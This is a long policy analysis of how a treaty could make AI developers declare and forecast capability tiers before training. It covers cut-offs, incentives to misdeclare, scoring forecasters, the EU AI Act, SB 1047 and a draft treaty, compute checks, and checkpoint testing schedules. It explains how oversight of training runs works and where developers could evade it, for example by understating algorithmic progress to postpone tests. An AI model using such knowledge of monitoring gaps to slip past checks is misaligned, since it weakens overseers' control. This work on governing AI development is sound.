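A declaration that names a single tier is the easiest to act on. The developer knows which safeguards to build before the run, inspectors know which duties to check, and later tests can show whether the declaration was right. But a developer with a 10% chance of reaching the higher tier would make the same declaration as one with a 90% chance, so inspectors with limited staff could not tell which run to visit first.

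Probabilities preserve that difference. They also keep the forecast separate from the judgement about how harmful each error would be, as Elkan recommends for classification software. If governments later decided that a missed tier was twice as harmful as they had thought, they could apply a new cut-off to existing declarations without asking for new forecasts. But duties would still have to begin at some probability, and a developer that knows the cut-off is 9.1% has a reason to report 8%. One training run could not prove that forecast wrong, since a model with an 8% chance of reaching a tier will sometimes reach it.

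Ling and Sheng describe a partial remedy for inaccurate probabilities. If forecasts rank cases in the right order, past results can show where to put the cut-off. For tiers, this would require a record that includes enough models that reached the higher tier. Developers could also adjust their reports once they knew the new cut-off.

OpenAI has come close to presuming the higher tier in its own planning. In December 2025, it said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It noted that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). When scores rise that fast, a forecast based on the last model can be too low.

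Presuming that a model will reach the tier unless the developer shows otherwise protects people even when nobody can forecast well, and it gives the developer a reason to share its trial-run results. But near the threshold, even an honest developer may be unable to show that an untrained model will stay below it. Smaller developers that cannot afford many trial runs might then have to take on duties meant for the leading companies. A treaty could exempt runs that use far less computation than any model known to have reached the tier, as long as it lowered the exemption level as methods improved.

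A developer that declares only inputs doesn't have to forecast the model's tier. It reports things it controls and outsiders can check, and nobody has to decide whether a wrong prediction was dishonest. Where forecasts are very poor, this may be the best a treaty can do. But models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ greatly in ability, so the treaty body would have to estimate the tier itself, and it would know less about the training recipe than the developer.

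A combination would probably work best. The developer would declare its inputs and its probabilities, and a cut-off set in the treaty would convert the probabilities into a tier. If the developer had too few past forecasts to support its standard deviation, the presumption would apply. Some disputes would remain. OpenAI's November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed thresholds based on perplexity, accepts that interpreting shared standards will always take some judgement.

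### Reasons to declare too low or too high

The 9.1% cut-off counts losses to everyone, but a developer pays for the duties itself while most of the harm from a missed tier falls on others. Suppose a missed tier harms society ten times as much as needless duties would, but harms the developer only as much as the duties would. The developer's cut-off would then be 50%, so it would gain by declaring the lower tier even if it privately thought the model had a 40% chance of reaching the higher one.

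Competition adds to the pressure to declare a low tier, since a rival that does so can start training sooner. OpenAI says that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September 2026 hurt its competitive position. OpenAI has an interest in its rivals accepting the same limits, but the problem it describes would also exist under a treaty.

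A fine for every missed tier could bring the developer's cut-off back down to 9.1%, but in the example it would have to be nine times the cost of the duties. Honest developers who missed a tier would also have to pay it, and some would respond by declaring every run high.

Developers may also have reasons to declare too high a tier. A company that has already built the safeguards for one model pays little extra to apply them to the next. As the cost of needless duties approaches zero, so does the cut-off, and the higher tier becomes the cheaper choice for almost any run. Declaring the higher tier also protects the company from blame if something goes wrong.

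OpenAI's placements show how common a high label can become. In 2025 OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High in all three categories. It then treated ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that either met the definition of High. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July 2026 OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, from the flagship, Sol, to the lower-cost Terra and the cheapest, Luna. OpenAI placed new versions of Sol and Luna in the same tier that August.

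The models became more capable over this period, so these placements may all be correct. But a label shared by the flagship and the cheapest model can't help inspectors choose between them. If developers declared 38 of 40 planned runs high and inspectors could visit ten, the declarations would rule out only two runs.

The label would be more useful if it separated "likely to reach the tier" from "cannot rule it out". The same duties could apply to both, but inspectors could give priority to models likely to reach the tier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, for example, that OpenAI first concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical tier for Astra.

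### Scoring the forecasters

A treaty body could reward accurate probabilities with a low Brier score. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the squared difference between the declared probability $r$ and the result (1 if the model reached the tier, 0 if it did not). If the developer really believes the probability is $p$, its expected score is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the declared probability $r$ equals the probability $p$ that the developer believes. But the incentive to be honest is weak for small probabilities. A developer that believes the probability is 10.6% and declares 5% worsens its expected score by only about 0.003, and it avoids the higher duties. A good record would therefore have to bring the developer a valuable benefit, such as faster approval of its next run.

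It would also take a long time to catch such a developer, because few runs would reach the tier. Suppose it declares a 5% chance of reaching the tier for models that reach it 10.6% of the time. A treaty body that accepted a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest developer would need roughly 120 comparable runs to have an 80% chance of detecting this. No company is likely to complete that many large runs before its methods change.

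The share of correct declarations is a poor measure of how well a developer chooses tiers. Ling and Sheng note that when one class is rare, software trained to maximise accuracy tends to predict the common class every time. If one run in 20 reaches the higher tier, a developer that always declares the lower tier will be right 95% of the time but will miss every higher-tier model, and those are the models the treaty was meant to catch.

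Scoring how close each forecast comes to the actual test score would provide evidence faster, because every run produces an error in points whether or not the model reaches the tier. Developers could also estimate the probability of passing lower scores, such as 150 and 160, which models reach more often. Poor forecasts at these levels would be a reason to distrust a developer's declared tier, though good ones would not prove that it can predict an unusually capable model. Independent testers should measure the final score, since a developer could make its forecast look accurate by testing the model half-heartedly.

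### Tolerating honest errors

Even a perfectly honest developer will miss some tiers. If each of its runs has an 8% chance of reaching the higher tier, it should declare the lower one every time, and it will be wrong about once in 12 runs. The test ban's allowance for one or two slight breaches a year would be easy to exploit, because a developer could plan to use it up. An alternative rule, with invented numbers, might work as follows:

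- The higher duties apply as soon as tests place the model in the higher tier or new evidence raises the chance above the cut-off, even if the developer did nothing wrong.
- The developer reports any change that could raise the forecast within five days, the notice period for additional chemical activities. A change to a higher tier takes effect immediately, but a change to a lower one requires the treaty body's approval.
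- The developer submits its forecast, standard deviation and trial-run results before training. It pays no penalty for a miss if this information was honest, it followed its plan and it reported changes on time.
- The treaty body expresses each error in standard deviations, $z = (\text{actual score} - \text{forecast})/\sigma$, and investigates any $z$ above 2.
- It also combines the errors from the developer's last $n$ runs as $Z = (z_1 + \dots + z_n)/\sqrt{n}$. If $Z$ exceeds 2, the developer must add its average past error to future forecasts.

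A developer might repeatedly forecast 165 with a standard deviation of 3 and produce models that score 170.5. Each model is just inside the higher tier, and each error is 1.83 standard deviations, too small to start an investigation. After two runs, $Z$ is 2.59, and the developer must add 5.5 points to its next forecast, which puts it in the higher tier. If the rule instead allowed two breaches a year, the developer could continue this pattern indefinitely at two runs a year.

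The rule can also expose a bias before any model reaches the higher tier. If five models in a row score 168, each error is one standard deviation and $Z$ reaches 2.24. A developer with unbiased forecasts would still exceed the limit by chance in about one of every 15 sets of five runs, so the consequence should be a correction to its forecasts, not a fine.

Suppose a single model scores 180 against the same forecast, an error of five standard deviations. If the errors were normally distributed, this would happen about once in 3.5 million runs, so the declared standard deviation was almost certainly wrong. The higher duties begin at once, and the treaty body investigates. A penalty would be justified if it found that the developer had switched to a better training method without reporting it, but not if it found that an ability had appeared without warning.

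The developer could not have protected itself by declaring a large standard deviation. To bring the error within the limit, it would have had to declare a standard deviation of at least 7.5 points. The model's chance of reaching the higher tier would then have been about 25%, well above the cut-off, so the developer would have owed the higher tier's duties from the start.

The rule handles repeated small overruns better than a single large miss. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the Nixon and Ford administrations expected to detect any sustained programme of Soviet tests above the limit. A treaty body could also detect repeated overruns by AI developers, but an investigation after one large miss cannot recover stolen parameters.

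For the most dangerous tier, governments could lower the cut-off instead. If missing a tier were 1,000 times as harmful as imposing needless duties, the cut-off would be about 0.1%. A developer with a standard deviation of 3 would then need a forecast below about 160.7 to declare the lower tier. But this calculation depends on the odds of very rare errors, and a handful of past forecasts provide almost no evidence about them. It would be safer to presume the higher tier for any run that might plausibly reach it.

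## Laws and treaty drafts that require notice before training

Several governments have tried to make developers report large training runs in advance. Most of these rules call for an estimate of computation, and few call for a forecast of the model's capabilities. The EU's rule has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

### The EU's two-week notice

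*Article 52* of the AI Act requires a company whose model meets the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day it reaches the threshold, or of the day "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company should know. Developers reserve chips long before a run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before they start the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the developer must keep track of its computation and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold.

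The notice can be very short, but it must give the estimated computation to two significant figures, such as $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and explain how the developer arrived at it. The developer doesn't have to describe what the model will be able to do or get permission to start. If the developer finishes its estimate the day before the run begins, the notice could reach the Commission 13 days into training. Officials would then know that a large run exists, but inspectors would not have had time to prepare for it.

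The duty applies to models that a company intends to place on the EU market. A treaty concerned with theft or with accidents during development would also have to cover models that a company or government keeps for its own use.

The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a developer that estimates $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could use as much as $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the $10^{25}$ threshold. To be sure of staying below the threshold, its estimate would have to be under about $7.7 \times 10^{24}$.

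The total also depends on what the developer has to count. If it generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. Such research would normally include small trial runs for fitting a scaling law. The developer can also leave out the computation that trained a larger model from which the new one learns, so a small model could stay below $10^{25}$ FLOP even with a very capable teacher.

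A capability forecast matters only if the developer contests the classification. The developer can argue that its model will not match or exceed the most advanced models. The Commission then expects any benchmark results the developer has or can forecast, "for example based on scaling analyses", and strongly advises it to describe the model's design, data, training techniques and expected use of tools. The developer has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Planned safeguards do not count as an argument, because the classification depends on what the model can do. If the Commission agrees with the developer, the developer must still submit a new notice after any substantial change in the facts.

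This is close to the presumed higher tier described in the previous section, and it shows a drawback of that approach. Only developers that expect a fairly weak model have a reason to submit a forecast. The Commission could therefore collect low forecasts and learn little about how accurate forecasts are for the most capable models.

The baseline for the comparison also changes, because the European Commission judges a model against the leading models at the time of the notice and expects the level that counts as most advanced to rise. A developer planning a year-long training run might therefore have to show that its future model will be less capable than today's best models.

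### A forecast of the next tier

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety and security working groups led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule about forecasting tiers. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Each company that signs defines its own tiers of systemic risk. For each risk with tiers, it must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model "that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their ...".

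The company can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It can also use forecasts made jointly with other companies. The Code treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a company that makes an honest estimate and misses the date has not broken a commitment.

The estimate is part of a company-wide safety framework, which the company must complete within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The company then has five business days to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. If a company used all the time available, the office might not receive its first estimate until about seven weeks after the company knew a run would pass the threshold, when training could be well under way.

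The forecast also differs from an advance declaration because a company could estimate that it will probably reach its next tier in 2028 without saying which training run will get it there. A company that has reached its top tier has no next tier to forecast. OpenAI, for example, has already placed Astra at Critical, the top of its scale, for cybersecurity.

Companies and officials are still working out how to make these estimates. METR (2025) published a sample framework with a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories discussed combining companies' estimates into a view of the whole industry. A combined estimate would reveal less about each company's plans, but that would also make it little help in deciding which run to inspect.

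### What the United States tried

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report planned and ongoing training of the most powerful models, along with their security measures and safety test results. Scholefield and colleagues give its threshold as $10^{26}$ FLOP. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report each quarter any plans to start a run above the threshold within the next six months. A run planned that far ahead would usually have appeared in two reports before it began. The proposal covered security and test results but did not require a forecast of the planned model's abilities.

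President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 because his administration saw it as an obstacle to innovation. The department had not yet finalized the rule, and the reports had not yet shown how well companies predict their own plans. No federal rule appears to have replaced the order.

California came closer to requiring a forecast with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The first version would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could make one only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. It would then have certified its reasons to a new state office under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make the determination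 could still have trained the model, but it would have had to take precautions first and test the model afterwards.

Under the bill, a developer that made the determination in good faith but turned out to be wrong would still have complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the stricter duties. Unlike the "whoops" clause in the test ban, this rule required specific steps after each error but did not limit the size or number of errors.

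Critics objected that nobody can rule out dangerous abilities in a model that does not exist yet, and that the threat of perjury would frighten developers. Legislators removed the determination in 2024 but kept the requirement to adopt a safety protocol before training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

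SB 53, which California adopted the following year, does not require notice of a planned run. It covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The largest must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and a report when they release a new model. They must also report serious incidents and periodically send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

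New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required a company to publish a safety protocol before starting a training run that would make it a large developer. The final law follows California's approach more closely and does not appear to require notice of individual runs.

### A draft treaty that bans large runs

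The most detailed notice rule is in a draft treaty published online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that nobody should build artificial superintelligence under present conditions, and the draft would create an international agency to prevent it. Under *Article IV*, the rules for a training run depend on its size:

| Size of run | Rule |
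|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No notice or approval |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Report to the agency before starting |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, or $10^{23}$ for post-training | Banned |

The lower limit for post-training matters because any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.

A report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The state must also give the agency's staff supervised access to all the data, with a log of what they look at. The agency can refuse the run if its staff don't get enough access. It can also ask for any other documents. These could include a capability forecast, but the draft does not require one.

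If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved. This protects developers from an agency that ignores them, but the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by saying it needs more time. A state's only recourse is then to appeal if the delay is excessive. The agency also approves a set of small changes in advance, which the developer can make during training as long as it reports them, so researchers have some room to improve their methods. Once training has begun, the agency can ask for checkpoints and order a pause.

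The limits are very low by current standards. Chinchilla, the 2022 model with about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, would have to be reported. Google's PaLM, from the same year, would exceed the ban, and the invented run of $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would be 170 times the ban's limit. The draft has little need for capability tiers because it keeps models so far below the feared level that a forecasting error should not matter, much as the chemical rules leave a wide gap between declaration and inspection. It would also stop anyone from training a model close to today's leading ones.

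The website's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the numbers as guesses that need further study, but they are consistent with one another. States would have to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of exactly 16, running at 40% of its peak, would take about 18 days to reach the reporting threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP and about five years to reach the ban threshold of $10^{24}$. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a run that needed a report but would have trouble completing a banned one.

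The agency's head could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it. This would let the agency adjust thresholds as training methods improve, but a developer could lose permission for a run it had already planned.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow training runs above a computation threshold if government AI safety institutes test the models during development and accredited auditors check the developer's security and management. If an institute decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to pause the model's development. The institutes would set and revise the threshold, and could supplement it with other measures.

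It sets no deadline for notice, but the institutes would have to approve the intervals between tests, so a developer would need to present its plan early. Including an expected tier in the plan would be useful because an institute could schedule more tests for a run that might reach a dangerous level. Under Article IV, by contrast, the developer's own forecast would not affect whether the run was legal.

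Other drafts would start regulating at very different amounts of training compute. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds from $10^{21}$ FLOP, proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to $10^{25}$, proposed by PauseAI. Tolga Bilge's draft would restrict runs above $10^{23}$ FLOP to a joint international laboratory and prohibit those above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$. These compute bands are also tiers, but a developer can usually tell before a run starts which one it will fall into.

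| Rule | What triggers it | When notice is due | Capability forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP, reached or expected | Two weeks after the developer knows | Only to contest the classification |
| EU Code of Practice | Signing the Code and notifying the Commission | Framework four weeks after the notice | Date of the next tier, for the whole company |
| US Commerce proposal, never adopted | $10^{26}$ FLOP, planned within six months | Quarterly | None |
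| SB 1047 as introduced, later amended and vetoed | $10^{26}$ FLOP, or expected performance equal to a 2024 model of that size | Before training | Needed for an exemption from stricter duties |
| Article IV of the draft treaty | $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Before training, with 30 days for review | None required |
| Scholefield and colleagues' proposal | A threshold set by safety institutes | Not specified | Not specified |

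### Why computation is the usual trigger

A legal duty needs a trigger that a company can recognise and a court can apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, points out that a regulator can estimate training computation before a run and verify it afterwards. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) likewise relays the argument that computation is measurable early and that outsiders can check it. If a company declares $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and uses $4 \times 10^{25}$, everyone can see the error. A dispute over whether a model is High or Critical is harder to settle because the parties first have to agree on what the tests mean.

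The alternatives that Scholefield and colleagues review are also hard to put into law. Nobody has an objective measure of training data quality, and a model's design and algorithms are hard to quantify. Parameters are easy to count, but their number doesn't reflect how much data the model is trained on. The European Commission chose computation for its general definitions partly because it reflects both model size and the amount of data, though the Commission acknowledged that it is an imperfect proxy for capability.

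The burden of proof also remains in dispute. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries, but concede that developers cannot yet explain how their models reach conclusions. A law that required such evidence before training could amount to a ban on any run near the threshold. A computation threshold initially avoids this dispute because it only determines which developers must answer further questions.

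Computation is only a rough guide to capability, though, as GPT-5 showed. A fixed threshold also covers more models as chips become cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. An agency could not inspect them all closely, and a declared probability for each tier would help it choose which to inspect closely.

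The amount of training computation therefore works best for deciding who must send a notice, and the notice can then include the forecast. A developer that expects a weak model still has to report the run and show its reasoning, which it could avoid if the forecast were the trigger.

### Recomputing the declared total

An authority's simplest check is to recalculate the training compute from the plan in two ways, from the hardware (chips, speed, utilization and time) and from the model (about $6ND$). The two results should roughly agree. In the invented run, 50,000 chips could perform $4.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 100 days at full speed. If the developer declared a model and dataset that needed only $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the chips would be working at 14% of their peak, which would mean either that the run is very inefficient or that the plan leaves out part of the training.

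The compute estimate depends on details that only the developer may know. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates that a run of 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100 chips uses $8.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP if the chips achieve 30% of their peak. At 40%, the total would be $1.08 \times 10^{22}$, enough to require a report under Article IV. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, Epoch AI counts only those parameters, so the authority also has to know the model's design.

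This check can't show whether the data are unusually good, whether post-training will greatly improve the model, or whether the developer will follow the plan. It exposes some secrets, namely the size of the model and dataset, the number of chips and the timetable. These would interest rivals but are much less sensitive than the training code.

### Refitting the scaling curves

If the notice includes a forecast of loss or test scores, the authority can refit the curve to the developer's trial runs. It could also leave out the largest run, predict its result from the others, and measure the error. Besiroglu and colleagues found the fault in Hoffmann's formula by refitting it, so a check could catch an honest mistake as well as an exaggerated claim of accuracy.

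But the authority would see only the results that the developer submitted. In the earlier example, models score 40% on a test with $10^{21}$ FLOP and 60% with $10^{22}$, so the direct formula predicts about 75% at $10^{23}$. If the developer trained the larger trial model badly and reported 55%, the same formula would predict about 68%. The reported scores would be real and the formula would fit them exactly, but the forecast would be 7 points too low. The authority also couldn't use refitting to predict an ability that all the trial models lack.

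The trial results would be valuable to a competitor because they show how much performance a developer gets from each FLOP, and sometimes which changes to the training recipe helped. An authority could reduce the risk of a leak by examining the results on the developer's premises and keeping only the fitted curve and its error.

### Rerunning small models

The authority could retrain some of the small models to check whether the results are real. *Article VII* of the draft treaty lists a similar method for checking how states use their chips, in which the agency reruns declared workloads at its own facility.

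If a developer falsified the results for two of 16 trial models and the authority reran four models at random, it would have only a 45% chance of picking at least one of the falsified ones. The authority would do better to always rerun the largest model, which usually has the most influence on the forecast, and choose the other three at random.

The largest trial model also takes the most computation to repeat. In ByteDance's experiment, it used nearly 4% as much computation as the final model. For the invented run, 4% would be about $6.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. An agency with 10,000 chips of the same kind would need about 20 days to repeat a trial of that size. An agency with fewer chips might have to use the developer's chips under supervision, and then it would have to trust the hardware or inspect it first.

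A rerun can give a slightly different score without any cheating, because chips can add numbers in a different order and the small differences can grow during training. An ability that appears only in some runs might vanish if the authority changed the random seed, so the authority should use the original seed and data order for this check. It should also agree beforehand on how large a difference it will accept.

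Even an exact match would show only that the small models were real. The developer could have withheld better trials or could still switch to a stronger recipe for the large run. This check also exposes more than any other, because the authority needs the training code and data. Supervised access and access logs, as in Article IV, would help identify who had seen a secret, but the inspectors would still know it.

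### Comparing the logs with the plan

Once training starts, the authority can compare the declaration with the developer's records, such as the hours each chip worked, electricity use and network traffic. For example, if each of the 50,000 chips drew one kilowatt for 100 days, they would consume 120 gigawatt-hours. A much higher meter reading would suggest that the developer had used more chips or trained for longer than declared.

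Meters on the chips can give more detail. The forum post *flop around and find out llm training workload size* tried to estimate the size of a training run from their readings. The memory meter showed how often the memory was active but not how much data it moved. Readings from the links between chips were more informative, because chips that train a model together must exchange updates. The test used only two V100 chips and a program that imitated real training, so it can't show how well the method would work in a large data centre.

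The measured total may also differ from the declared one for legitimate reasons. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving these repeated operations out of the count, and the Commission allows this. If a developer repeated the entire forward pass in each training step, the chips would perform about $8ND$ operations, but the developer would correctly declare $6ND$. An inspector would then measure a third more computation than declared, and could not explain the difference without knowing about the repeated operations.

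It is even harder to tell what the computation achieved. During reinforcement learning, a model writes large numbers of answers, and this can look much like ordinary customer use. A better training method may make the model more capable without changing the total amount of computation. Logs also cover only the chips the authority knows about, so the developer could do extra training in another data centre.

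Even records without any text or code can reveal secrets. Network traffic can indicate the model's size, and the pattern of work shows how the developer divides training among chips. According to the commentary on *Article VII*, checks should give the agency only the information it needs, to protect military secrets and users' data. That is easier when inspectors are checking whether a large run is taking place than when they are estimating how capable the model will be.

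## Reassessing the tier at checkpoints during training

Inspectors can learn from logs how much computation a training run has used, but they can learn what the model can do only if someone tests it. Developers regularly save checkpoints during training, so they can test the model before the run ends and replace part of the original forecast with a measurement at each checkpoint.

### From a saved copy to a decision

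The draft treaty that bans large runs would let its agency ask for checkpoints and order a pause. A treaty with capability tiers could add a procedure like this one, which is an illustration:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint at a point named in its declaration and keeps an unaltered copy for the treaty body.
2. It compares the checkpoint's loss with the forecast for that point in the run.
3. It tests another copy for dangerous abilities, using the best available tools and prompts and a version that rarely refuses.
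4. It updates the probability that the finished model will reach the higher tier.
5. It continues, amends the declaration or pauses.

Comparing losses takes little enough work that the developer can do it every day. The developer should compare the model's current loss with a forecast based on the trial models' losses at the same stage of training, because formulas such as Hoffmann's describe finished runs. A loss below the forecast suggests that the model will be more capable than expected. A higher loss is only weak evidence that it will be less capable, since the cause may be a fault that engineers will soon repair.

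To update the probability, the developer can combine the original forecast with a new one made from the checkpoint. Let the original have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and the new one mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the combined forecast is

$$\mu = \frac{\mu_0/\sigma_0^2 + m/\tau^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\tau^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{1}{\tau^2}$$

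In the earlier example, the forecast was 165 with a standard deviation of 3, which gave a 4.8% chance of reaching the higher tier at 170. If a checkpoint halfway through the run then gives a projected final score of 170 with a standard deviation of 2, the combined forecast is 168.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.7. This raises the chance to 18%, which is above the 9.1% cut-off used earlier, so the developer would have to declare the higher tier.

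The two forecasts may share a mistake, such as the same wrong guess about post-training, in which case the formula makes the result look too certain. If the developer relied only on the new forecast, the chance would be 50%. The declaration would be the same here, but the difference would matter to inspectors choosing between several runs.

If the developer has already built the safeguards that the higher tier requires, it can amend the declaration and continue training. Otherwise, it should pause until they are ready.

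### How far apart to test

Early company policies tied testing to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data. OpenAI said in its first framework in 2023 that it would test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold in 2024. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies' policies, found that they typically planned tests during training as well as before and after deployment.

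Testing each time total computation grows by a fixed factor makes sense if ability rises with the logarithm of computation. But in a run at constant speed, most of these tests come early, when the model is weakest. If the factor is $k$ and one test falls at the end of a 100-day run, the previous test falls on day $100/k$. The table compares this schedule with testing after every tenth of the run, using Hoffmann's formula with the corrected constants for the hypothetical run of one trillion parameters and 29 trillion tokens.

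| Interval | Last test before the end | Further fall in loss | Score gain at 200 points per unit of loss | Score gain at 2,000 points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Day 50 | 0.007 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Fourfold | Day 25 | 0.016 | 3.3 | 33 |
| Sixfold | About day 17 | 0.023 | 4.6 | 46 |
| Every tenth of the run | Day 90 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 2 |

Even the sixfold interval does little harm if scores rise slowly, but if they rise steeply, a model could go from harmless to dangerous after its last test. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, can develop fully over about a fivefold increase in computation, so it could appear between two tests spaced sixfold apart. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set three-month intervals, mainly to catch progress from fine-tuning, but this run would end less than three months after day 25 or day 17.

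The schedule also depends on how much compute was used to train the last model the developer tested. If that was $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the hypothetical run of $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP is only 4.25 times as large. A twofold interval would then require tests on about days 47 and 94, a fourfold interval would require one on about day 94, and a sixfold interval would require none during the run. If the developer judged its new algorithms to be three times as efficient, the sixfold interval would require a test on about day 47. A developer could therefore postpone a test by understating its algorithmic progress, and outsiders would have trouble proving it.

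These multiples no longer appear to be in use. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) apparently sets no compute interval between tests. Under its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI assesses models it has deployed externally and, for risks from circumventing oversight, some that it uses internally. Anthropic's current policy relies more on analysis and argument, and later versions of Google DeepMind's framework rely more on regular tests with an early-warning threshold.

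OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes two required safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. This is a sensible way to control access, but the whole 100-day run would fall within the research stage, so a treaty would still need a rule for testing during the run.

Tests scheduled at fixed shares of the run are easier to verify, because inspectors can count tokens or chip-hours without estimating how good the algorithms are. If the developer extends the run, it should keep testing at the same token intervals. Otherwise it could declare a short run, take the last test and keep training for another month without testing.

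The developer could also schedule the next test according to how close it expects the model to be to a tier. Suppose a checkpoint on day 60 scores 158, scores are rising by 0.4 points a day, and the standard deviation is 3. If the developer tests again when the expected score reaches 166, at which point the chance of having passed 170 is 9.1%, the next test is due 20 days later, on day 80. If scores were rising twice as fast, it would be due on day 70. This approach concentrates expensive expert tests in the periods when the model is expected to be near a tier. It would miss an ability that appears without warning, so a treaty should also require cheaper automated tests at fixed fractions of the training run.

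### Forecasting the finish from partial training

A developer that can project a model's final score from a checkpoint doesn't have to wait for the model to come close to a tier. Hu and colleagues built a neural network that predicts later scores from the first 20% of a run. On a 100-day run, it would forecast the final score on day 20. They trained it on runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters and tested it on models with 70 million to 12 billion, including a 7-billion-parameter model with a different kind of architecture.

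The error averaged 2.0 points but varied widely between tests. It was 0.5 points on HellaSwag, 1.4 on ARC-Challenge and 5.3 on BoolQ, where always guessing the average score would have given an error of 7.0. The network also correctly predicted which of two training set-ups would do better 76.6% of the time.

Part of the improvement came from using the probabilities a model gives to 256,000 individual tokens instead of their average. A model that is mediocre on every token can have the same average loss as one that is excellent on easy tokens and poor on hard ones. The usual S-shaped curve uses only the average. Its error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new random seeds, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which no forecaster would have.

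Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, gave each token a weight that reflects how much it reveals about a particular ability. In their examples, tokens that require reasoning get high weights for a reasoning test. They add up the weighted losses and convert the total into accuracy:

$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{Acc} = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1+e^{-\alpha(S-\beta)}}$$

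Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, $w_i$ is the token's weight, $n$ is the number of characters in the text, and $\gamma$ is the score from guessing. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the curve's shape. A small language model proposes the weights, and the software adjusts them until one curve fits the known scores of many models.

The team fitted the weights to open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and tested the weights on models with 20 to 72 billion. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, converted from the published squared errors.

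| Test | What it covers | Plain average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 24.1 | 4.8 |
| CMMLU | Academic subjects in Chinese | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| C-Eval | Academic subjects in Chinese | 16.3 | 6.1 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday events | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 27.3 | 7.9 |

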